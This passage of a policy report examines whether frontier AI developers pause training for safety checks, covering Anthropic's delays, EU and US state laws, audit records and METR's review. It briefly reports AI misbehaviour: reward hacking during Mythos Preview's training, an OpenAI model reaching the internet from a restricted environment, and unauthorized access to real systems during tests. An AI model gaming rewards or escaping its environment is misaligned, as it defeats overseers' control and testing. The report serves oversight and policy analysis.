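This flexibility is also the main reason for suspicion. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training one set of models and was moving on to post-training them, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders could test this by comparing the gap with those between earlier runs, or by examining the original schedule and how the company used its processors. Another commenter thought a false claim would be too risky, because Amodei had made it so publicly that someone inside the company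 would expose it. That makes the claim somewhat more credible, but an employee could expose it only if they knew that the schedule had not really changed.

Even a genuine delay may do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a six-week delay would postpone them by a median of only two or three days. Anthropic's research would continue during the delay, so the later run could presumably start with better methods and make up most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the delay's effect.

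Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. A company can lose six weeks of its lead over a rival while the date at which AI becomes dangerous hardly moves. The delay's value for safety depends mostly on how much better protected the new model is when training starts. If Anthropic used the six weeks to close a security gap that could have let someone steal the weights, it would matter little that dangerous abilities arrived only two days later.

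Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company had been on the stock market for only 11 days, and a single day's movement can have many causes. Still, the rise suggests that investors do not always punish a developer for slowing down.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

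On 2 September Nolan counted Anthropic as the second of the leading developers, after OpenAI, to reveal that it had paused some advanced training. By that count, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had revealed no such pause. The reports by ABC News and Lotz on Anthropic's November delay do not mention a similar step by another company. Nolan's count may not include Chinese developers, whose models Amodei puts 6 to 12 months or less behind the leading American ones.

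Nolan reports that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing frontier development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves endorsed it within hours. According to Constantin, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models the day before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay.

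Other developers have not reported pausing, but they may have done so. Engineers routinely restart runs from earlier checkpoints when hardware fails or the loss jumps, and they rarely announce it. A developer could likewise discard three days of RL over reward hacking without outsiders noticing. These companies may also have found nothing that called for a pause, or found something and continued.

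### Release delays before 2026

In March 2023 an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4. No leading developer announced that it had complied. The best-known delays before 2026 involved finished or nearly finished models, but people sometimes cite them as if they were pauses in training.

OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after about seven months of testing and refinement. Checks made during that time could affect the product and its safeguards, but they came too late to stop the model from acquiring its abilities. Some of the gap may not have been a delay for safety, since a company also needs time to turn a model into a product.

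Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, Amodei recalls in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. The technology was so new that the company was unsure how safe it was, and Anthropic did not want to start a race. The delay came just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Amodei believes it had real commercial consequences. He describes a delayed release, not a pause in training.

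A later delay had no stated connection to safety. Anthropic had planned to release Claude Opus 3.5 in 2024, but Amodei later promised it only "at some point". The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* describes this as part of an industry-wide trend of delays to more capable models.

The table compares these cases with those of 2026, using the kinds of pause defined earlier. OpenAI's 2026 pauses are in a separate table above.

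| When | Developer and action | What prompted it | Kind of pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2023 | Anthropic held back the first Claude for about six months | Doubts about safety and fear of starting a race | Delaying a release |
| August 2022 to March 2023 | OpenAI tested and refined GPT-4 before release | Preparation for release, including safety work | Delaying a release, at least in part |
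| 2024 | Anthropic put off Claude Opus 3.5 | No safety reason given | Delaying a release |
| February 2026 | Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's RL | Signs of reward hacking | Rolling back |
| April 2026, for about a month | Anthropic froze changes to its RL environments and withdrew flawed ones | More faults than staff could handle, and accidental training on the chain of thought | None of the defined kinds |
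| April to early summer 2026 | Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers and some researchers to security and related work | Security risks growing faster than its defences | None of the defined kinds |
| Summer 2026, for several weeks | Anthropic paused higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Unauthorized access to real systems during tests | Stopping after an incident |
| Announced November 2026 | Anthropic held back general release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers that needed improvement | Delaying a release |
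| November 2026 to at least January 2027 | Anthropic put off pre-training its next model | A higher internal standard for security and alignment | Postponing a run |
| Up to 2 September 2026 | Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had revealed no training pause, by Nolan's count | Not applicable | None reported |

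## What does the law require during training, and how can outsiders tell whether checks were done?

None of the main laws on frontier AI sets a fixed interval for testing a model while it trains. The EU's code of practice comes closest. Developers that sign it agree to run lighter tests throughout a model's development, but they choose when. California can fine a developer for breaking its own published framework, so a testing interval written into that framework is binding there. A breach would be hard to prove because the developer holds almost all the records of when tests were due and when they took place.

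### The EU's trigger points

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", and it presumes such a risk once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or of learning that it will. A developer usually knows from its plans that a run will pass the threshold, so the duty can arise before training ends. The notice concerns the size of the training run and doesn't have to include test results.

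The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, covers testing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU AI Act. The European Commission says the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) accept that model evaluations "are integral along the entire model lifecycle". The law firm Kennedys summarises the resulting duty as "lighter-touch model evaluations at trigger points throughout the model's lifecycle". A trigger point can be an amount of training compute, a length of time or a stage of development. These lighter evaluations can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's standards for a full evaluation.

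The developer chooses its own trigger points for testing and must justify them in its safety framework, which it shares with the Commission's AI Office. One company could test at every doubling of compute and another only once, at the end of pre-training, but an official can read either schedule and ask why the company chose it.

Before release, the developer must complete a full risk assessment and show why the remaining risks are acceptable. After release, it must reassess the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate.

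Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, but it can show compliance in another way.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement starts on 2 August 2026 and includes powers to request information, access models and recall them. Under the Act, fines for these companies can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code isn't law, so missing a trigger point is not in itself an offence, but it would weaken the company's claim to have assessed its risks as the Act requires, and the Commission could act on that.

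### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover how they assess dangerous capabilities, use outside assessors and handle risks from internal use. The law sets no testing schedule and doesn't require any test during training. Before or at release, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments.

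The law requires developers to follow their frameworks, so a testing interval written into one is binding. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. If this law had applied in 2024, and Anthropic had put its three-month rule in such a framework, finishing three days late could have led to a fine.

A developer can avoid this by changing the framework. It must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it faces no penalty for dropping an interval. The legally enforceable framework may also differ from the one the public knows. Anthropic says in a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy that it deals with SB 53's definitions and thresholds in "separate compliance frameworks". Breaking a promise in the scaling policy therefore does not automatically violate California law.

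The fine is also small compared with the cost of stopping. At the earlier illustrative price of $200,000 an hour for an idle cluster, the $1 million maximum for one violation would cover five hours, so a developer would save money by paying the fine instead of halting for a day. An EU fine could be much larger. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, or 125 idle days at the same price.

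New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. A late test is not in itself a safety incident, so neither state's reporting deadline would normally reveal one.

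Illinois has gone further on verification with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. An annual auditor might arrive many months after a developer missed a test, in time to establish that it was missed but probably too late to affect the training run.

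### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

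Neither deadline requires a test during training. The Accord could still affect training if the standards cover how a company approves the next stage of a run, or if the auditors can examine checkpoints and test records. The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the standards are ready, so the auditors may have no common standard to apply at first. The companies promised the White House that they would meet both deadlines, but the law doesn't require them to.

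### Five records that would settle the question

To confirm that a check was on time, an outsider would need to know when it was due, how much compute the run had used by then, which checkpoint the testers examined, what they did and found, and what the company decided.

An outsider can easily work out when a check is due under a calendar rule, because the date depends only on when the last round of tests ended. For a rule based on compute, the outsider needs the cluster's log. Suppose a developer trains on 100,000 processors, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and the run achieves 40% of that speed. The cluster then performs about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day, and the run passes the EU's threshold on day 3 and California's on day 29.

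An auditor can compare such a log with records of the model's size and training data. At six operations per weight for each token, a model with a trillion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens needs about 10^26 operations. If the log shows only half that many, then the log, the recorded number of weights or the recorded number of tokens is wrong.

Belfield recommends collecting this kind of information before a run starts. Companies would state the expected start and end dates, the planned compute, the kinds of data, and how they will monitor the model's abilities during training. They would also name the teams and outside bodies responsible for testing and say how many weeks each will have. Others could then compare the plan with what happened. Setting a test's due date before training also makes it harder for the company to move the date once the test becomes inconvenient. Belfield accepts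 that dates and compute can be commercially sensitive, and suggests companies could give some details only to governments.

Outsiders could not check Anthropic's old fourfold rule from a compute log alone, because effective compute also includes gains from better algorithms, and only the developer has the experiments needed to estimate those gains.

Verifying a checkpoint's identity is a simpler technical problem. A program can calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number in a checkpoint file. A developer could send each checkpoint's hash to a third party on the day it saves the file, without revealing the weights. If an auditor later recalculated the hash and it matched, they would know that the file was unchanged and had existed by that date. The hash would not show that this was the run's latest or most capable version, so the auditor would also need a list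 of all the checkpoints saved around that time.

The test record should include the start and end dates, the version of each test, the elicitation methods and every attempt, including failed ones. Otherwise a company could run a test five times and report only the most reassuring result. Charnock and colleagues recommend that outside evaluators keep access to the same version of a model, partly so that they can repeat the tests and prevent such selective reporting.

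The record of the decision should show who made it, when, and which results they had seen. If the company approved further training on 1 June but received the results on 10 June, it completed the test, but the results did not influence the decision.

### Four ways to check a developer's claims

| Route | What the outsider can see | Main difficulty in confirming dates |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own report | Whatever the company publishes | Nobody outside can compare it with the original records |
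| External review of a Risk Report | A nearly complete report, plus answers to questions | The reviewer mainly assesses the company's argument, after the event |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal tools, data and staff | The company can refuse requests and remove evidence from the published findings |
| Statutory audit | Whatever the law entitles the auditor to see | In Illinois, the first audits are not due until 2028 |

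A developer's own report is the least expensive and most common source of evidence. It can be candid, as Anthropic's account of its 2024 lapses was. SB 53 also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they have followed their frameworks, but enforcing that rule depends on someone discovering a false statement.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, an external reviewer receives a Risk Report within a week of the company's board receiving it, and is asked to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic can withhold only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewer must have no financial interest in the company, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. The reviewer also judges whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable and whether they affect any disagreement with the company.

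These terms let a reviewer see Anthropic's reasoning clearly, but not necessarily the records behind it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on both redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review. METR noted that Anthropic relied substantially on private evidence for the February 2026 report, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR did not assess whether the company was right to leave this evidence out of the public version.

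METR (2026) could still find weaknesses in the argument. It objected that the survey had too few participants and too little detail in its questions, and that people answer such questions unreliably. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate it completely.

A less prominent promise in the same policy may be more useful for enforcing deadlines on testing. About once a year, Anthropic will commission an outside review of whether it followed its main procedural commitments. The reviewer could help settle the dispute over Claude Mythos Preview by finding out when the company decided that the model posed significantly greater risks. But Anthropic has removed its testing intervals, so the reviewer will have no deadlines to check for tests during training.

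Evaluators embedded in a company can see more. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an arrangement, announced on 15 October, in which the evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) likens their access to an employee's. Anthropic can still require some redactions. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

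Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. At the lowest level, evaluators can only send it questions and read the answers. At the middle level, they can also see some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. At the highest level, they can examine it fully and retrain it. The paper treats information about the model and time to work separately from these levels. Information matters most for confirming a test date. An evaluator with full access to the weights but no dated logs can measure what a model does now but can't tell whether the developer tested it in March.

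Giving outsiders more access also creates security risks. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems. It believed they had not reached sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues suggest precautions such as temporary accounts, limits on what each evaluator can see, and logs of who opened which files.

An auditor appointed under a law would depend less on the developer's invitation. The audit's independence would still depend partly on who chooses and pays the auditor. If the developer does, a firm that hopes to be hired again has a reason to avoid offending it.

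### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed example of access by invitation is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR set out to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research, not to check whether Anthropic had tested its models on time, but it needed some of the records that such a check would require.

A METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

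*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models, but it did learn when models had become available to most employees. Outsiders rarely see that date for a model that is never released. A reviewer with the date and the test records could establish whether staff had begun using a model before its tests were complete.

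Compute records were harder to get. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. An evaluator whose access depends on the company's consent can't insist on finishing such a check.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says more simply that the company is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year ago. METR's finding covers only well-specified tasks, and gains on those may not carry over to open-ended work.

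The main public evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 it has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate. The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only uncertainty in the models' scores. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the increase.

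METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the current increase to AI, though with substantial uncertainty. If the overall rate has doubled, AI alone would account for a rise to about 1.8 times the old rate. However, one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Writing code faster does not shorten the wait for a training run to finish. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

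Readers can't check much of this. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions cover key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. An outsider would need the estimates of algorithmic progress to tell when a model had reached four times another's effective compute.

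Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. That concern is reasonable for training methods but applies less to test dates, which a company could disclose after releasing a model without telling rivals how it built the model.

METR disclosed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate of the speedup was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested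 that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, but it matters because Anthropic's automated-research threshold uses the figure 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public wording was literally consistent with its central estimate but obscured how close that estimate was to 2.

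Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. So it isn't clear whether any current model is past the threshold and therefore subject to the policy's rule on mandatory outside review.

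METR's review came out on 5 November, 113 days after the date of the models it covered. At twice the old rate of progress, models can improve as much in that time as they once did in more than seven months.

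## Should training wait for the result of a check?

Training should probably wait for some results but not all. A full assessment can take a month, and OpenAI is the only developer known to have interrupted training because of a capability test, so most pauses would have ended with permission to continue. The case for pausing is much stronger when a quick test has already produced a worrying result, or when the next stage of training is itself risky. A developer can also keep training but temporarily bar its staff from using the new model. Anthropic announced a limited trial of this in November 2026.

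### Three designs

| Design | Risk it removes | Risk it leaves | Who bears the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a copy while training continues | Discovering a danger only at release | The model improves while testers work, and training itself can cause harm | Nobody, unless the tests take processors from the main run |
| Stop at fixed points until a result is in | Growth during the assessment, and harm from training that the result would have ruled out | Growth and harm between stops | The developer, and customers waiting for the model |
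| Continue training, but bar use of the new model until testers have assessed it | Harm from the developer's own use, including faster work on a more dangerous successor | Harm during training | The developer's researchers and other staff |

None of these designs protects the weights from theft. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that merely storing a powerful model's weights could be an unacceptable security threat. Stopping a run keeps the weights from becoming more valuable to a thief, but the latest checkpoint is still on the company's machines.

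*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a detailed version of the third design. The developer would send an auditor the hash of each checkpoint, then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a set period, which would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The rule would cover a whole family of models once any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so staff couldn't avoid the rule by using an unfinished version. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

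Developers often use a model themselves while they hold back its release. *Beware delaying public deployment* advises against delaying release unless the developer also delays development and internal use. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sees an advantage in releasing a model to the public before the developer uses it for AI research, since this helps society respond. But releasing a model before testing is finished creates a risk of misuse, so the developer would have to complete the usual tests before release and still wait until after release to use the model for research.

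### What a stop achieves

Only pausing training until the check is finished can prevent harm that arises during training. In September 2026 an OpenAI model gained internet access from a restricted training environment, and testing a copy of the model would not have closed that security gap. A developer that pauses before first giving a model hacking tools, for example, can test the model's abilities and check the environment before anything goes wrong. The best times to pause are therefore probably just before major changes in the training, even if the pauses are then unevenly spaced.

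Pausing training also keeps a result from going out of date. If training continues for another month, the company would lose that month's computing by going back to the version it checked.

If a developer agrees beforehand that a run will stop by default, the people who want to resume it have to show that doing so is safe. Otherwise, a worried tester has to persuade executives to interrupt the run. OpenAI had no rule for stopping by default ready for Astra.

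But a default stop is weak if it can be lifted too easily. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) considers a system in which auditors can halt development if a company's safety argument doesn't convince them. He expects it to fail because nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, and because the pressure to continue will be great. Companies might then carry on as before "with a stamp of approval".

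### What a stop costs

Suppose a developer stops a 100-day run three times, each time for a 25-day full assessment. The run then takes 175 days, and at the illustrative price of $4.8 million a day, the idle cluster costs $360 million. If each stop is only for three days of automated tests, the run is delayed by nine days and the idle cluster costs about $43 million. If the developer runs the automated tests on a copy of the model and stops training only when they raise an alarm, most runs lose no time.

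Some late results are also fairly easy to act on. Anthropic describes looking for signs of misalignment, trying to identify the cause, and rewinding fine-tuning as far as necessary before trying again. It did much the same when it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training. Rewinding can remove unwanted behavior that testers find in time, but it can't undo a theft or a break-in.

Stopping training may also discourage testing. annawang considered blocking training of the next checkpoint as well as use of the current one, but decided against it because developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Researchers would also keep improving their methods during the wait, so the next model might improve more sharply once training resumed. Westover sees a similar problem with halts that depend on a bad result, because a developer that fears such a result has a reason to avoid tests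 in which its model might misbehave, such as cybersecurity evaluations. A fixed-length wait avoids that problem because it applies whatever the tests find.

### Does a developer that stops alone only lose ground?

Competition was Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME in February 2026 that Anthropic would not have helped anyone by stopping model training. He saw little sense in one-sided commitments while competitors raced ahead.

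In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, Decker (2026) similarly argues that companies can reduce risk by paying for more monitoring or by delaying when a situation looks dangerous, but that they need a lead and some market power to do so. He thinks that if the leaders paused now, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. This is an argument against a general pause, but it supports short stops after a worrying result, since Decker counts such delays among the uses of a lead.

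Critics of Anthropic's change replied that risk reports and outside evaluators still leave the decision to the company, which will not choose a costly delay unless forced to. Defenders of the new policy answered that these measures prepare the way for laws that would bind every company.

The argument resumed in November over "SURA", short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", which the writer Scott Alexander opposed. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes Alexander's alternative as a plan for the careful companies to build dangerous AI well before anyone else and use their lead to make it safe. Buterin objects that this is functionally the same as the plan of those who simply want to win the race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, points out that Alexander still supports a global pause, so they disagree less in practice than it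 seems, but thinks anyone who keeps building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason. Amodei denies that Anthropic's strategy is to rush to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI, and says the company hopes others will copy its practices.

Irving (2026) answers Kaplan more directly in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposing that one company stop its frontier training, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if the others don't follow. The company would define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with rivals. It would fall somewhat behind, but only while it waited for a response. Deciding when to resume could be difficult, though. Irving himself notes that companies seldom act on the ambiguous evidence that conditional promises depend on.

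Much of this debate is about stopping development altogether, but a check takes days or weeks. If a developer has a 90-day lead, a two-week stop uses up at most 16% of it, and three such stops 47%. So Kaplan's argument is strong against an open-ended pause or stopping for a full assessment several times in every run, but weak against one short stop after an alarm. Nine months later, Anthropic itself postponed its next pre-training run, although no rival had promised to do the same.

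### Anthropic's 14-day wait and the longer one proposed for law

Amodei's November essay describes two waiting periods, and Häggström (2026) quotes both passages in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Anthropic's own wait lasts 14 days, during which the company will not use a new frontier model to improve later ones. For the whole industry, Amodei suggests a legally required wait, "set at perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", for frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities". A qualified agency could lengthen this wait substantially.

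Both waits are meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. Amodei compares the longer wait to a control rod in a reactor. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) cites pressure from investors and competitors as the reason for the gap between 14 days and the 60 to 90 he recommends. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen its wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from starting work on the next generation immediately.

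Anthropic's wait has several weaknesses as a way of giving testers time. It ends on a set date, whatever the testers have found by then. Fourteen days is enough for automated tests and some expert work, but not for the 25-day assessment in the earlier example, which would fit easily into 60 days.

The 14 days also begin after training, and the quoted wording does not mention checkpoints that staff use while training continues, as Anthropic's employees did with early versions of Mythos Preview. Anthropic may intend to cover such checkpoints, but annawang's proposal covers them explicitly.

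The restriction applies only to capabilities research. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that safety and security teams can use the model during the wait. The quoted wording also doesn't prevent other staff from using it for ordinary work. The exemption for safety work makes sense because testers need the model. But Mythos Preview's worst behaviour appeared in ordinary internal use, which the wait would still allow. Parekh adds that Amodei calls Anthropic's measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

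Other parts of the proposed law come closer to an interim check. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks each time they began training it or using it internally, and the government could block the training if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Parekh also lists capability thresholds that would stop a model's training or deployment if its safety and security hadn't kept up. Stopping because of a test result would then be a legal duty. But a threshold can stop a run only if someone measures the model during the run, which an assessment at the start doesn't do.

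### How much time would the waits buy?

The AI Futures Project mainly objects that all of these waits are far too short. Lifland writes that researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, so making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown". Because the US lead over China is much shorter than that, the group wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown.

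Lifland used the group's forecasting model to estimate the effect of both waits. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the latest version of that model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from the longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, for 60 to 90 days |
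| Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for 60 days |

These estimates come from versions of the same model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty. He generously assumed that the longer wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement.

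The delay to superintelligence can exceed a single wait because each new generation of models adds another. Häggström assumes six more generations before people lose control of AI, so six 14-day waits would add 84 days if no progress happened during them. Gould and Bostock's figure is lower, at 37 days, because research continues during the waits using the previous model, which is only slightly behind.

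Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to advance alignment. Even the longer wait, 126 days, is only about a third of a year.

Other proposals go further. Westover suggests a ban on using models less than six months old for AI research, and *How to pace the US frontier* suggests about nine months. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting research on new capabilities to 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think even that would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

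How long a wait should be depends on its purpose. If alignment needs years of research, a few months won't make much difference. If the purpose is to let testers finish before a model starts speeding up work on its successor, 60 days could be enough and 14 would at least cover the automated tests. Lifland supports the 14-day trial partly because it gives Anthropic practice.

Westover would rather impose such limits now than wait for a bad result. He compares a company that plans to stop only when a model proves dangerous to a driver who brakes at the edge of a cliff. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. His colleagues at the AI Futures Project had earlier argued that a limit based on assessed risk, if done well, would be better than a fixed one because it would slow development most when the danger was greatest. They also warned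 that companies would pressure the assessors. A fixed limit is easier to enforce, but it delays harmless models too.

### Pausing together

If the main problem with stopping is that rivals carry on, the obvious solution is for them to stop too. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI proposed that when a model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause some of its research and development and notify other developers, who would pause related work. They would all study the capability, add safeguards, and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. The paper considered four ways of enforcing this: public pressure, an agreement between developers, a shared auditor and a legal requirement.

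Under the scheme, honestly reporting a bad result would put a company at less of a disadvantage, since it would no longer be the only one to stop. Developers would also have reason to watch one another's tests closely, because a rival's false alarm could halt their work. They would need common tests and a common definition of failure, which they still lack. Competition law is another obstacle. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

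OpenAI's finding about Astra in August 2026 shows how far developers are from such a scheme. On 18 August OpenAI said it was pausing some of its work on new models. According to Axios, Anthropic had said days earlier that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Anthropic may have been right about its own models, but no shared test existed to settle the question, and OpenAI's result did not oblige any other company to act.

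### Fixed intervals when progress speeds up

If the pace of progress doubles, a test every three months allows as much change between tests as one every six months used to. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's pace was 1.3 to 3 times what it had been, which means three months would now cover about four to nine months of progress at the old pace. At METR's central estimate of double, Anthropic would have to test about every six and a half weeks to allow no more change between tests than its original three-month rule did. The six-month limit that replaced that rule would now allow a year of progress at the old pace.

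Halving the interval may still not be enough, because an assessment doesn't get shorter when models improve faster. In the earlier example with 100 hacking tasks, a model that had just scored 39 could really do 47 and would be dangerous at 70, which left a margin of 23 tasks. A quick check had to raise the alarm early enough for a two-week assessment to finish before the model reached 70. If the model learns *r* new tasks a week, the longest safe interval between quick checks is 23/*r* weeks if training pauses for the assessment, or 23/*r* − 2 weeks if it continues. The table ignores the time the quick checks take.

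| Tasks gained per week | Longest safe interval if training continues during the assessment | Longest safe interval if training stops |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39 days | 53 days |
| 6 | 12 days | 26 days |
| 9 | 3 days | 17 days |

When the pace doubles, the interval between checks has to fall by more than two-thirds if training continues, but only by about half if it stops. At triple the pace, the developer has to check the model almost continuously or stop training once the alarm sounds. Faster progress therefore strengthens the case for stopping after an alarm, even though each day of stopping then sets the developer back further.

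Longer assessments would make this worse. annawang expects that waiting periods will need to be longer because more capable models have problems that take longer to find, such as those that appear when many copies work together or when a model works for long periods. If the assessment in the example took four weeks, a model gaining six tasks a week could become dangerous before the testers finished, no matter how often the developer ran the quick checks.

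A fixed waiting period holds back more progress when AI is improving faster. If the pace doubles, making researchers wait 60 days to use a new model holds back as much progress as a 120-day wait did before. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage of its nine-month proposal, which would have its largest effect if AI began improving very fast. But testers would still have only 60 days to examine a model that had changed twice as much.

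A calendar interval is still useful as an upper limit, but the developer should base it on the current pace and review it whenever that pace changes.
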